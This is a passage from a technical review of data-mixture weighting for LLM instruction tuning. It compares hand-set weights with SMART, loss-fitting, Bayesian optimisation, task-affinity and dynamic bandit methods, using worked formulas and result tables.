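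The numbers reported by Chen, Murray and colleagues may not carry over to instruction tuning. The team judged mixtures by how well a model predicted correct answers, which is a smoother measure than the share of answers it gets right. Their trial models had only 30 million parameters, probably too few to follow instructions usefully. Instruction-tuning trials would therefore need larger models, though each model would train on far less text.

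Weights can also go out of date when the underlying model changes. After tuning on the Tülu 3 mixture, Llama 3.1 8B scored 31.5 on MATH and Qwen 2.5 7B scored 49.4. The Qwen model might need less mathematics data or make better use of it, but the scores alone don't show which. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) describes a model with a new architecture that did better than Olmo 3 on knowledge tests after post-training but worse on long reasoning problems. Its developers expect adapting the data to help, but they had not yet tested this. Early results also depended on the software that generated the answers.

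Model size also matters. Chen, Ouyang and colleagues estimated how strongly each Tülu 3 dataset influenced each test, and found far fewer influential datasets for the 7-billion-parameter model than for the 0.5-billion one. The 3-billion model's pattern was much closer to the 7-billion model's. Systematic methods may have the same problem, since many of them save money by running their trials on very small models.

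### What other researchers can check

Outsiders can't reproduce a decision that another team made by intuition. They can't tell, for example, whether a different test result would have changed Google's final weights. Sometimes they can't even copy the finished mixture. Longpre and colleagues complained that they could not easily compare their work with Meta's because Meta had not released its processed collection or the way it mixed the examples. They published code for their own collection that lets users change the weights, so others can at least test alternatives.

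A written procedure also makes mistakes easier to find. RegMix, an earlier method for pretraining, recommended trial models with 1 million parameters, but Chen, Murray and colleagues found from its public code that the models had closer to 15 million. In their tests, models with at least 15 million parameters ranked mixtures in nearly the same order as a 1-billion-parameter model (correlation above 0.89). The match was weaker for models that actually had 1 million parameters (0.73).

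Systematic methods still require a lot of judgement. Chen, Murray and colleagues list seven decisions that users of these methods must make, and they found that earlier papers often gave no reason for their choices. The number of trial runs, for example, ranged from 4 to 512. Repeating such a procedure will give much the same weights, but those weights may still be poor.

Developers who set weights by hand could get many of the same benefits by recording each mixture they tried, its scores and what they expected. Before running their experiment, Kirouane and Petrocheilos wrote down a prediction that choosing training examples by the structure of the examples' reasoning would beat random selection by more than two points. The scores were 69.5 and 69.0, and the written prediction made it hard to present the result as a success.

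### The case for judgement

There are good reasons to think that setting weights by hand can be "simple but effective", as Longpre and colleagues put it. The first is that performance may be nearly flat around a good mixture. Near a smooth peak, the drop in performance grows with the square of the error in a weight. If a weight that is off by 10 percentage points lowers performance by one point, a weight that is off by 5 lowers it by only a quarter of a point, which many experiments could not detect.

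The available evidence is consistent with this. The overall averages of Chen, Ouyang and colleagues' 76 mixtures all fell within about three points of one another, and Meta's scores barely changed with the size cap once it was below 4,096. But the 76 mixtures were random variations on Tülu 3's hand-set weights, so they show only that scores vary fairly little near a carefully chosen mixture. On the same collection, Shin and colleagues found that equal mixing lowered scores by about five points.

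Experienced developers also know things about the data that can't be learned from test scores. Lambert and colleagues found that some of their candidate datasets contained questions from the tests, and removed 11.3% of one mathematics dataset because it overlapped with MATH. An algorithm that maximised the MATH score could have given the contaminated dataset more weight. Developers can clean the data before they run an algorithm, but only if someone suspects a problem.

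Systematic methods often build on this knowledge. Chen, Ouyang and colleagues centred their trial mixtures on the Tülu 3 weights because people had already refined them extensively. Chen, Murray and colleagues found that the starting point for their trials affected the final loss, which was 0.763 with a well-chosen starting point, 0.765 with size-proportional weights and 0.797 with a poor starting point. They also got better results when they moved the calculated weights part of the way back towards size-proportional ones, because the exact optimum of the fitted formula partly reflected errors in the formula.

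Automated methods don't always improve on hand-set weights either. In tests by Chen, Ouyang and colleagues, DoReMi, a well-known method that trains a small model to set the weights, produced a worse mixture than Tülu 3's hand-set one. The researchers' own method and their version of RegMix both found better mixtures than the hand-set one, but both relied on scores from dozens of finished training runs.

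## How does SMART compute task weights, and does it beat hand-set ones?

SMART calculates a weight for every task from the text of its prompts, without trial runs. Renduchintala and colleagues proposed it in 2024 as an alternative to manual tuning and intuition. With Llama 2, SMART beat Flan's hand-set weights at four of five budgets. With two other models, it did no better on average than Flan's weights. The gain with Llama 2 may not come entirely from the weights, because SMART also changes which examples the model sees.

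### Diminishing gains

The S in SMART stands for "submodular". A submodular function scores sets of items, and an item adds no more to a large set than to a smaller set inside it. If every item in X is also in Y, and v is not in Y, then

f(X ∪ {v}) − f(X) ≥ f(Y ∪ {v}) − f(Y).

Suppose a collection has four tasks. Tasks A, B and C all involve judging whether one sentence follows from another, and each has a similarity of 0.9 to the other two. Task D is sorting a list, and it has a similarity of 0.1 to each of the others. Every task has a similarity of 1 to itself.

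One submodular function, called facility location, finds the closest match in the chosen set X for each task in the collection and adds up those similarities:

f(X) = Σᵢ max(sᵢⱼ for j in X),

where sᵢⱼ is the similarity between tasks i and j. Adding B to an empty set gains 1 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.1 = 2.9. If A is already in the set, adding B gains only 0.1, because A already represents B and C almost perfectly. Adding D to a set that contains A gains 0.9, so D would be the better second choice.

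### Choosing tasks one at a time

There are about 10³⁹ ways to choose 16 tasks from the 1,840 in Flan 2022, too many to check, so SMART uses a greedy algorithm. It starts with an empty set, calculates how much each remaining task would add, takes the task that adds most, and repeats. Choosing 16 tasks this way takes fewer than 30,000 calculations. SMART also records how much each task added when it was selected, and later turns these gains into weights.

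If the function is monotone, meaning that adding an item never lowers the score, the greedy algorithm is guaranteed to choose a set that scores at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible score for a set of that size. No fast algorithm can guarantee more for all such functions unless the widely believed conjecture that P ≠ NP is false.

To choose tasks, the final version of SMART uses a function called graph cut:

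f(X) = Σᵢ Σⱼ sᵢⱼ − λ × Σⱼ Σₖ sⱼₖ,

where i runs over the whole collection, and j and k run over the chosen set. The first part rewards tasks that resemble many others. The second penalises similarity within the chosen set, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

Renduchintala and colleagues set λ to 0.4. The documentation of the software library they used, submodlib's *Graph Cut*, describes the function as monotone for any λ below 0.5, so their setting meets the condition. We can check this from the gain for adding task v:

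gain = 1 − λ + (similarity to all other tasks) − 2λ × (similarity to tasks already chosen).

With λ = 0.4, the gain from adding the last task in the collection is 0.6 plus a fifth of that task's total similarity to the others, which is positive. With λ = 0.6, the gain would be 0.4 minus a fifth of that total, which is negative in any large collection.

The argument assumes that no similarity is negative, a requirement stated in the documentation for *Graph Cut* in another library, apricot. SMART uses cosine similarity, which can be negative, though that is probably rare for averages over many English prompts. Apricot also applies λ to the reward instead of the penalty, so the equivalent setting there is 1/0.4 = 2.5.

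The guarantee is of limited use because it applies to the graph-cut score of the chosen tasks, not to the quality of a model trained on them. It also makes no difference in the paper's main experiments, which keep all 1,840 tasks, because every algorithm would select the same set. In those experiments, the greedy algorithm determines only the order of the tasks and their gains.

### Turning gains into weights

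To measure similarity, Renduchintala and colleagues used GTE-large, a small language model that converts text into an embedding, a list of numbers representing its meaning. They embedded each prompt in Flan 2022, averaged the embeddings within each task, and calculated the cosine similarity between every pair of averages. They then ran the greedy algorithm and gave task j, with gain gⱼ, the weight

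wⱼ = (1 + gⱼ + gⱼ²/2) / Σₖ (1 + gₖ + gₖ²/2).

For gains of 3, 1 and 0, the values of 1 + g + g²/2 are 8.5, 2.5 and 1, which sum to 12. Dividing each by 12 gives weights of 71%, 21% and 8%. With a budget of 25,000 examples, the tasks would supply about 17,700, 5,200 and 2,100.

The expression 1 + g + g²/2 is the first three terms of the Taylor series for eᵍ. The standard softmax formula uses eᵍ itself, which would give more uneven weights of 84%, 11% and 4%. Under both formulas, a task with no gain still gets some weight.

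The weights depend on the size of the gains as well as their ratios. Gains of 30, 10 and 0 give weights of 89%, 11% and 0.2%, while gains of 0.3, 0.1 and 0 give 39%, 32% and 29%. Graph-cut gains grow with the collection because each gain is a sum over all the tasks in it. In a large collection, a task's weight is therefore roughly proportional to the square of its gain.

The order in which tasks are selected also has a large effect on their weights. If all 1,840 tasks had a similarity of 0.8 to one another, none would be more representative than any other, but graph cut would still give the first task selected almost five times the gain of the last, and so about 25 times the weight. With a budget of 25,000 examples, the first task would get about 33 and the last would get one.

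### Does SMART reduce redundancy?

SMART is meant to favour a few representative tasks over others like them. The table applies the published formulas to the four tasks described above.

| Task | Facility location: gain, weight | Graph cut (λ = 0.4): gain, weight |
|---|---|---|
| A (inference) | 2.9, 64% | 2.5, 43% |
| B (inference) | 0.1, 9% | 1.78, 28% |
| C (inference) | 0.1, 9% | 1.06, 17% |
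| D (list sorting) | 0.9, 18% | 0.66, 12% |

In this example, graph cut gives the three inference tasks 88% of the mixture, compared with 75% under equal mixing, though it favours one of them over the other two. At λ = 0.4, the reward for resembling other tasks outweighs the penalty for repetition, so the redundant group gains weight and the unusual task loses it.

Like equal mixing, SMART depends on how finely the collection is divided into tasks. If we split list sorting into three tasks with a pairwise similarity of 0.9, its total weight rises from 12% to 49%. Under equal mixing, it would rise from 25% to 50%.

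The ranking of the real tasks shows the same tendency. The three tasks made from ANLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, all rank in the top ten of 1,840. Ten of the top 128 tasks are versions of one reading-comprehension dataset, QuAIL. The bottom 128 are mostly short programming-like exercises, such as reversing a list or checking whether a year is a leap year. They count as unrepresentative because few tasks in Flan 2022 resemble them, but that is little evidence of how useful they are to a model.

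### Picking examples within each task

After setting the weights, SMART chooses examples from each task, again with a greedy algorithm. This stage uses facility location, with similarities between individual prompts instead of task averages, so it favours representative examples. Renduchintala and colleagues also divided each task's examples equally among its prompt templates, which vary in whether they include worked examples and answer options.

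The best way to choose examples seems to depend on how many each task supplies. With 200,000 examples in total, facility location did best when there were many tasks. With fewer tasks, and so more examples from each, choosing examples that differed from one another worked better. Renduchintala and colleagues suggest that a small sample should cover the typical cases, and that variety becomes more useful once it does.

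### Results with Llama 2

The SMART paper tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 for one pass over each mixture and tested it on MMLU and BBH with no worked examples in the prompt. The table gives the combined score, in which MMLU counts for 71%. The hand-set column uses the 40/32/20/5/3 weights for Flan's five sources, with random sampling within each source.

| Budget | Size-proportional | Equal | Hand-set | SMART |
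|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 38.05 | 36.27 | 40.05 | 39.80 |
| 50,000 | 39.14 | 41.04 | 41.49 | 43.03 |
| 100,000 | 41.16 | 42.11 | 43.18 | 44.96 |
| 200,000 | 43.79 | 43.96 | 44.73 | 46.70 |
| 400,000 | 46.01 | 46.29 | 46.26 | 47.65 |

SMART beat the better of the two default rules by 1.4 to 2.9 points at every budget. With 200,000 examples, it scored higher than any of the alternatives did with 400,000. Training on all 17.6 million examples gave a score of 49.03.

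The comparison with the hand-set weights matters more, because developers can copy Google's weights instead of using a default. The hand-set weights beat SMART by 0.25 points at 25,000 examples, but SMART led by 1.4 to 2.0 points at the larger budgets. The hand-set weights helped most when data was scarce. They beat the better default by two points at 25,000 examples but had no advantage over it at 400,000.

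Most of SMART's advantage over the defaults is on MMLU. On BBH it did worse than size-proportional sampling at the two smallest budgets, scoring 30.05 against 31.67 at 25,000 examples. If both benchmarks were weighted equally, SMART's lead over size-proportional sampling at that budget would shrink from 1.75 points to 0.74.

On BBH's algorithmic tasks, SMART scored below size-proportional sampling at every budget except the largest. At 50,000 examples, SMART scored 20.10 and size-proportional sampling scored 26.49. SMART's low weights for list and programming exercises cannot fully explain the gap, because equal mixing, which does not penalise those exercises, also scored below size-proportional sampling at every budget except the largest.

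We can't say exactly how reliable these differences are. The scores for the default rules are averages of three runs, but the paper doesn't report the spread between those runs, or how many runs it used for SMART and the hand-set weights. Still, SMART is unlikely to have led at four successive budgets by chance.

### Results with Mistral and Falcon

Renduchintala and colleagues repeated the comparison with two other 7-billion-parameter models, Mistral and Falcon. Falcon scored zero on BBH even after tuning, so its results cover only MMLU.

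| Model and budget | Size-proportional | Equal | Hand-set | SMART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 25,000 | 52.69 | 51.65 | 53.24 | 53.33 |
| Mistral, 50,000 | 53.75 | 53.16 | 54.15 | 53.80 |
| Mistral, 100,000 | 54.24 | 54.57 | 54.14 | 53.75 |
| Mistral, 200,000 | 55.25 | 54.71 | 55.27 | 55.40 |
| Falcon, 25,000 | 23.09 | 21.10 | 26.16 | 22.73 |
| Falcon, 50,000 | 19.86 | 22.96 | 25.66 | 26.31 |
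| Falcon, 100,000 | 20.88 | 24.85 | 27.47 | 27.22 |
| Falcon, 200,000 | 24.70 | 24.39 | 27.63 | 30.96 |

SMART beat the hand-set weights in four of these eight comparisons and lost the other four. With Mistral, the two never differed by more than 0.4 points, and SMART scored below all three alternatives at 100,000 examples. Mistral was by far the strongest of the three models, and the choice of mixture affected it less. Its scores with the best and worst of the four mixtures differed by at most 1.7 points, compared with up to 3.9 for Llama 2.

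The Falcon results are hard to interpret. Random guessing would score about 25% on MMLU, and nine of the 16 scores are below that. The model had to write out its answer, and the scoring accepted only exact matches, ignoring punctuation and capitalization. Some mixtures may therefore have scored better mainly because they taught Falcon to answer in the right format.

### Do the weights or the examples explain the gain?

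SMART chooses typical examples from each task, while the default rules and the hand-set weights were tested with random examples. No published run combines SMART's weights with random examples, or the hand-set weights with SMART's examples. Either run would help show how much of the gain comes from SMART's weights and how much from its choice of examples.

A grid search that Renduchintala and colleagues used to choose SMART's two functions provides indirect evidence. They tried facility location, graph cut and the log determinant, which favours items that differ from one another, both for weighting tasks and for choosing examples. The table shows Llama 2's scores when graph cut set the task weights, so the rows differ only in how the team chose the examples.

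| Budget | Facility location | Graph cut | Log determinant | Hand-set weights, random examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 39.80 | 40.84 | 40.61 | 40.05 |
| 50,000 | 43.03 | 40.98 | 42.28 | 41.49 |
| 100,000 | 44.96 | 43.92 | 43.61 | 43.18 |
| 200,000 | 46.70 | 45.91 | 46.21 | 44.73 |

With the weights unchanged, changing how examples were chosen moved the score by 0.8 to 2.1 points, about as much as SMART's lead over the hand-set weights. Ten of the 12 combinations beat the hand-set weights, which suggests that the task weights contribute something, but this could also be because all three ways of choosing examples are better than random sampling.

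The team also used the same two benchmarks to choose the functions in the grid search and to report the results. Picking the best of nine combinations this way makes SMART look somewhat better than it would on new tests. The bias is probably modest, since most of the combinations with graph cut did well and the team kept one pair of functions for every budget. At 25,000 examples, that pair ranked fourth of the nine. The best pair scored 41.38, which would have beaten the hand-set weights.

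The choice of function for weighting tasks affects scores far more than any of the differences above. With facility location, scores were between 25 and 29 at the three smaller budgets, at least ten points below SMART. Renduchintala and colleagues explain that facility location gives very large gains to the first few tasks and tiny ones to the rest, and the weight formula then exaggerates the difference. If every pair of the 1,840 tasks had a similarity of 0.8, the first task selected would get 99.8% of the mixture. At 200,000 examples, scores recovered to between 41 and 44, which the paper does not explain.

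SMART needs no trial runs once its functions are fixed, but choosing them meant training 36 models, one for each combination of functions and budget. Google's leave-one-out table required eight trained models. A developer with a very different collection can't be sure that graph cut with λ = 0.4 would still be a good choice, and might need to repeat part of the search.

### What prompt similarity misses

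SMART gives every model the same weights because it uses only the prompts. A developer can therefore calculate one mixture and reuse it to train any number of models. But SMART can't give less weight to a task that a particular model already does well. Renduchintala and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest that information from the model being trained might improve the results. They also leave open how many tasks to keep.

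The embeddings also leave out the responses. Two tasks that use the same passages can have similar embeddings even if one asks for a summary and the other for a single word. This could be a serious omission, because differences in answer format often seem to cause interference.

Similarity is also the same in both directions, so Siboni and Rostami point out that SMART can't represent cases where task A helps task B but B harms A.

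### A retest on newer models

In November 2026, Chanda and colleagues, including Ramakrishnan, tested SMART again as a baseline for their own method. They used a pool of 309 tasks and six benchmarks, among them BBH, MMLU-Pro and IFEval. The table gives average scores. "Random" means drawing examples from the pooled data.

| Model and budget | Random | Size-proportional | Equal | SMART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
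| Llama 2 7B, 25,000 | 25.38 | 26.45 | 26.08 | 26.72 |
| Llama 2 7B, 50,000 | 25.88 | 26.34 | 27.13 | 25.97 |
| Qwen2 7B, 25,000 | 36.71 | 36.88 | 36.96 | 37.88 |
| Qwen2 7B, 50,000 | 38.09 | 37.57 | 37.82 | 37.83 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, 25,000 | 39.50 | 36.96 | 36.74 | 32.07 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, 50,000 | 39.76 | 41.31 | 41.15 | 32.22 |

The first two columns use essentially the same weights but differ by up to 2.5 points, even though each score averages three training runs. SMART's leads at 25,000 examples (0.3 points with Llama 2 and 0.9 with Qwen2) are therefore too small to mean much. The Qwen2 lead also comes entirely from IFEval, the instruction-following test. On the other five benchmarks, SMART averaged 37.4 and equal mixing averaged 38.5.

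With Qwen3.5, the newest of the three models, SMART did far worse than every default rule. Nearly all of the loss was on BBH and MMLU-Pro. At 50,000 examples, it scored 12.7 on MMLU-Pro, not far above guessing, while the default rules scored between 32 and 41. On the mathematics benchmark, it scored slightly higher than they did. This unevenness could mean that the mixture taught the model an answer format that BBH and MMLU-Pro didn't accept, but Chanda and colleagues do not investigate the cause.

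Chanda and colleagues had an interest in showing that their own method was better, and their pool of tasks was much smaller than Flan 2022, so their experiment does not replicate the original. It does show that SMART's advantage over the default rules does not reliably carry over to other collections and models. They did not test any hand-set weights, so the only direct comparisons between those and SMART are still the 13 from 2024, of which SMART won eight. All 13 used one set of hand-set weights, which Google had developed for its own T5 models rather than for Llama 2, Mistral or Falcon.

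## Have later methods replaced hand-set weights?

Systematic methods have not replaced hand-set weights, though several published since 2025 have beaten them in particular tests. Most developers who describe their mixtures still rely largely on judgement, as the Tülu 3 team did. Song and colleagues, who fitted curves for Ruyi2, are an exception. The newer methods predict good weights from small training runs, measure how tasks relate to one another, or adjust the weights while the model trains. The largest reported gains are over default rules such as equal mixing, which are easier to beat than weights set by experienced people.

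### Predicting loss from small runs

Li, Liu and Xing (2025), in *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, start from the idea that data from one domain, such as code, can partly stand in for data from another. If a mixture has N tokens, of which Nᵢ come from domain i, they predict that the model's loss on domain i will be

Cᵢ × (Nᵢ + kᵢ × (N − Nᵢ)^αᵢ)^(−βᵢ) + Eᵢ.

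The expression in the outer parentheses is the effective amount of data for the domain. It adds the domain's own tokens to the number of those tokens that the other domains' data is equivalent to. If a domain has 1 million tokens and the other domains have 4 million in total, then, counting in millions with k = 0.2 and α = 0.5, the other data is equivalent to 0.2 × √4 = 0.4 million of the domain's own tokens. The model should then do as well on the domain as if it had trained only on 1.4 million of the domain's own tokens.

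As the effective amount of data grows, the loss falls towards Eᵢ, a floor that more data cannot lower. Cᵢ sets how far above the floor the loss starts, and βᵢ sets how quickly it falls. For Llama 3.2 3B, Li and colleagues estimated β between 0.043 and 0.051. Doubling the effective data would remove only about 3% of the loss above the floor, so fairly large changes in the weights should make little difference.

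To estimate the constants, the team first trained a model on 660,000 tokens each of general instruction following, mathematics and code. They then changed the amount of one domain at a time to a third, half, double and triple the original. This took four runs per domain plus the shared first run, or 13 runs for three domains. An optimisation program then finds the weights that minimise the sum of the predicted losses for the full training budget.

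Each domain has five constants and five measured losses, so no measurement is left over to check the fit. The amount of other data is also the same in all five fitting runs, so they can show its total contribution but not how that contribution grows with more data. A large k with a small α can fit exactly as well as a small k with a large α, but the two predict different losses at larger budgets.

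The team tested the calculated weights on four models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, at budgets of 5, 20 and 200 million tokens. For comparison, they trained each model on 21 mixtures covering the possible weights in steps of one eighth. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the loss, so lower is better. The calculated weights gave an average perplexity 0.66% above that of the best of the 21 mixtures.

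The paper's abstract describes this 0.66% as the gap in per-domain loss, but it matches the published figures for overall perplexity. For individual domains, the average gap is about 1.9%. Part of that gap is unavoidable because the best mixture for mathematics usually differs from the best one for code. The overall gap widened with the budget, from an average of 0.3% at 5 million tokens to 1.1% at 200 million. The largest budget is about a hundred times the data in the first fitting run, so the formula extrapolates a long way.

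### How the calculated weights compare with Tülu 3

The grid shows that the method can find a good mixture with short runs, but nobody set those 21 mixtures by judgement. Li and colleagues also tested their method against the hand-set Tülu 3 mixture. They first sorted its data into six skills and removed non-English and very long examples. The table gives average scores on six tests.

| Model | Hand-set Tülu 3 | Equal tokens per skill | Equal examples per skill | Calculated weights |
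|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.1 | 49.1 | 47.7 | 50.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 61.1 | 63.6 | 60.2 | 63.8 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 64.4 | 67.6 | 68.5 | 68.0 |

The calculated weights beat the hand-set ones on all three models, but by very little on the smallest. On the two larger models, one of the equal mixtures did about as well as the calculated weights. So most of the improvement on those models came from moving away from the Tülu 3 proportions, and a developer could have achieved it without any fitting runs.

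The 70-billion result also depends on one test. On HumanEval, the 70-billion model scored 71.3 with equal tokens but only 44.5 with the hand-set mixture, which is below the 8-billion model's 47.0. A larger model is unlikely to be worse at coding, so it may have lost points because of the form of its answers. Without HumanEval, the hand-set mixture averages 64.4 and the calculated one 62.9. The Qwen result is more convincing, because the calculated weights beat the hand-set ones on all six tests.

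The calculated weights for the 70-billion-parameter model differed greatly from the Tülu 3 team's. Mathematics fell from 58% of the tokens to 13%, while safety rose from 5% to 25% and precise instruction following from 2% to 16%. Yet the score on IFEval, which tests precise instruction following, fell from 65.3 to 51.2. Tülu 3 has too few examples of this kind to fill a 16% share without repeating them many times, and the researchers suspect that the model overfitted. Perplexity on unseen examples of the same kind improved slightly, from 2.17 to 2.06, so the measure that the method minimises did not reflect the drop.

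The calculated weights did worse on a second collection, based on *Orca*. With the 70-billion-parameter model, they produced the lowest average perplexity of the four mixtures but scored 54.8 on the downstream tests, compared with 57.2 for the original proportions. They scored slightly below the original proportions on the 8-billion-parameter model and level with them on Qwen. Li and colleagues point out that the validation data differed from the tests. They had also divided this collection by source, and a source such as FLAN contains many kinds of task, so it is hard to predict which skill a change in its weight will affect.

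The paper reports no repeated training runs for any of these comparisons. Identical runs of the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model varied enough that the 2.7-point gain at that size could be mostly noise.

### Searching for weights with Bayesian optimisation

Li and colleagues' formula assumes a particular relationship between weights and loss. ADMIRE-BayesOpt, which Chen, Ouyang and colleagues tested on Tülu 3, uses the more flexible Gaussian process described earlier. The method treats the weights as a training setting, like the learning rate, and chooses trial runs one at a time.

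After each trial, this statistical model gives every candidate mixture a predicted score and a measure of uncertainty. The method then tries the mixture with the highest expected improvement,

E[max(0, y − y*)],

where y is the candidate's unknown score, y* is the best score so far, and E means the average over the scores that the model considers possible. Suppose the best score so far is 59.1. Candidate A has a predicted score of 59.2 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and candidate B has a predicted score of 59.0 with a standard deviation of 0.6. The expected improvement is about 0.11 for A and 0.19 for B. The method tries B, because B has a better chance of being much better than anything found so far.

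A second version also chooses the model size for each trial. It estimates how much a trial would reveal about the best possible score on the largest model, then divides that by the compute the trial needs. In the team's experiments, this version used the 0.5-billion-parameter model almost exclusively at first, then a range of sizes, and finally the 7-billion-parameter model. It found the best available mixture after about 94 hours of training time. The single-size version took 2.2 times as long, and the older methods took 4.4 times as long.

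These savings apply to the search and are little guide to how much better the resulting model is. The researchers had already trained every model, and the search looked up the scores. So "best" means the best of the several dozen variations on Tülu 3's weights that they had tried at the largest size.

Both the paper's method and RegMix found better mixtures than the hand-set one, even when all the trials were on smaller models. But the paper shows the hand-set mixture's score only on a graph, and the narrow range of scores among the 7-billion-parameter models suggests that the gain is modest.

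Some of the gain may also be luck. The team trained each mixture once at each model size, and the highest of 76 noisy scores will be about 2.4 standard deviations above the average even if all the mixtures are equally good. If the noise is similar to that of the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model, this adds about 0.3 points. The graphs also show the best score so far among the recommended mixtures on the 7-billion-parameter model, and a developer who ran trials only on a small model would not know which recommendation produced it.

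A newer method that predicts weights from small runs, *CausalMix*, appeared in July 2026.

### Measuring how tasks relate

The methods above work with three to 17 groups of data. With hundreds of tasks, the number of trials becomes a problem, so some researchers calculate the weights from measured relationships between tasks. *Learning Task Mixtures from Task Affinities* introduced one such method, TaskPGM, in 2025, and Chanda and colleagues revised it as TaskMixPGM in November 2026.

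As described earlier, the method compares how well models trained on single tasks predict one another's responses. Let Lᵢ(j) be the average log-probability that the model trained on task i gives to the responses in task j. The affinity between the two tasks is

Sᵢⱼ = ½ × [Lᵢ(j) − Lⱼ(j) + Lⱼ(i) − Lᵢ(i)].

An affinity near zero means each model does almost as well on the other's task as the model trained on that task. Most affinities are negative because training on a task usually gives the best predictions for it. Averaging the two directions hides any difference between them, a weakness the method shares with SMART.

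With the penalty on squared weights written out, the calculation maximises

ρ × Σᵢ Sᵢwᵢ − ½ × Σᵢ Σⱼ Sᵢⱼwᵢwⱼ − ½ × τ × Σᵢ wᵢ²,

where Sᵢ is task i's total affinity to the others, ρ sets how much that counts, and τ sets the size of the penalty.

Suppose there are three tasks, A, B and C. A and B have an affinity of 0.8 with each other, C has an affinity of 0.2 with both, and τ is 1. The table shows how the best weights change with ρ.

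| ρ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26.7% | 26.7% | 46.7% |
| 1/3 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 1 | 46.7% | 46.7% | 6.7% |
| 7/6 or more | 50% | 50% | 0% |

When ρ is low, the method gives extra weight to the unusual task, C. As ρ increases, it shifts weight to the two similar tasks and eventually drops C. With k tasks, the weights are equal when ρ = 1/k.

Chanda and colleagues wanted to keep about two-thirds of the tasks, so they set ρ to about 7.5 times the value that gives equal weights. Of the 309 tasks, 206 kept some weight. Removing the redundancy penalty at this setting would move only 3.5% of the total weight, so in practice the method ranks tasks by total affinity, drops the lowest-ranked third and gives more weight to those near the top.

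This ranking may not identify the most useful tasks. A task can rank high because training on it helps with many others, or because models trained on other tasks already predict its responses well. In the second case, its own examples may add little. An unusual task with a low rank might be the only source of an important skill.

### The cost and results of TaskMixPGM

Measuring the affinities required 309 fine-tuning runs on Qwen2 7B and 309 × 309 = 95,481 evaluations. Each run took little compute because the team trained only an adapter, a small set of added parameters, for each task. The whole process took about 16 hours on eight GPUs, or about 128 GPU-hours. Lambert and colleagues needed 192 GPU-hours to tune their 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model once. But the number of evaluations grows with the square of the number of tasks, so the 1,840 tasks in Flan 2022 would need about 3.4 million,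 or 35 times as many.

The table gives average scores on the six benchmarks used in the retest of SMART. "Best default" is the highest score among random sampling, size-proportional sampling and equal mixing. LESS is an older method that, for each benchmark, selects individual examples and trains a separate model on them.

| Model and budget | Best default | LESS | TaskMixPGM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B, 25,000 | 36.96 | 35.53 | 39.17 |
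| Qwen2 7B, 50,000 | 38.09 | 35.58 | 39.33 |
| Llama 2 7B, 25,000 | 26.45 | 26.44 | 27.93 |
| Llama 2 7B, 50,000 | 27.13 | 27.14 | 28.66 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, 25,000 | 39.50 | 44.98 | 48.17 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, 50,000 | 41.31 | 46.07 | 51.66 |

Chanda and colleagues averaged each score over three training runs, and their method had the highest average in every row. On the two older models, its lead over the best default was 1.2 to 2.2 points, less than the largest gap between two nearly identical default rules in the retest of SMART. Its consistent lead is therefore better evidence for the method than the size of any single lead.

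TaskMixPGM's leads of about nine and ten points on Qwen3.5 are too large to be ordinary noise. A large part comes from MMLU-Pro, where it scored 54.9 with 25,000 examples and the best default mixture scored 31.1. A model is unlikely to gain that much knowledge from a different selection of 25,000 examples. More probably, the default mixtures caused the model to lose knowledge or to answer in a form the test did not accept. Avoiding these problems is useful, but a person who looked at the model's answers might have avoided them too.

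These results show that measured affinities can improve on default rules, but not whether they improve on expert judgement, because none of the comparisons includes weights set by experts. The team could have built at least an approximate version of a published hand-set mixture, since the task pool draws on Flan 2021, T0, chain-of-thought data and Tülu 3.

The two versions of the paper also do not provide separate evidence. All 24 scores on Qwen2 and Llama 2 in the 2026 paper match those in *Learning Task Mixtures from Task Affinities* for the same type of affinity, but the reported settings differ. The earlier paper gives values that amount to ρ = 2, while the later one uses ρ = 0.024. By the later paper's calculations, ρ = 2 would keep only six of the 309 tasks. The earlier paper also measured affinities on training examples, and the later one on held-out examples. It is hard to see how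 such different procedures could produce identical scores, so the results need an independent check.

The earlier paper also reports results for a second measure of affinity, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two models' predicted probabilities and took about twice as long to compute. With this measure, the method averaged 26.55 on Llama 2 with 25,000 examples, almost the same as the best default rule, and 40.04 on Qwen2 with 50,000 examples, better than the main version. The choice of measure therefore changes the score by about as much as the method's lead over the default rules.

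### Adjusting weights during training

The right weights may change as a model learns. Training could emphasise a task early on, then reduce its share once the model has learned what it can from the examples. DynamixSFT, which Shin and colleagues tested on Tülu 2 and Tülu 3, makes such changes automatically. It treats the choice of dataset as a multi-armed bandit problem, which involves choosing repeatedly between options with uncertain rewards.

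At regular intervals, the method takes a small batch from each dataset and makes one temporary training step on it. The reward is the proportion by which the loss on that batch falls. The method then undoes the step and updates Qᵢ, a running average of the rewards for dataset i. With K datasets, the new weight of dataset i is

wᵢ = (1 − γ) × pᵢ × exp(βQᵢ) / Σⱼ pⱼ × exp(βQⱼ) + γ / K,

where pᵢ is the dataset's original share. β controls how strongly the weights respond to the rewards, and γ guarantees every dataset a minimum share.

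Suppose two datasets have original shares of 90% and 10% and running averages of 0.3 and 0.6. With β = 4 and γ = 0.2, the new weights are 68% and 32%. The smaller dataset gets about three times its original share because the model is learning from it faster. If the two running averages were equal, the weights would be 82% and 18%.

The method adjusts the original human-set proportions rather than replacing them, and they continue to influence the weights throughout training. If those proportions were poor, the method would start from poor weights and stay close to them.

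The reward also measures only how quickly the model improves on a dataset's own examples, not whether the improvement is useful or whether those examples help or harm other tasks. A dataset with an unusual but easily learned format could receive a high reward.

The table shows average scores on ten benchmarks. The hand-set column gives the scores for sampling each dataset in proportion to its size, which reproduces the published mixture. HBO is an older method that uses an additional network to adjust weights during training.

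| Model and collection | Equal | Hand-set | HBO | DynamixSFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, Tülu 2 | 24.84 | 26.67 | 26.99 | 27.70 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Tülu 3 | 28.67 | 31.42 | 31.68 | 33.07 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Tülu 2 | 46.68 | 50.00 | 50.98 | 52.57 |

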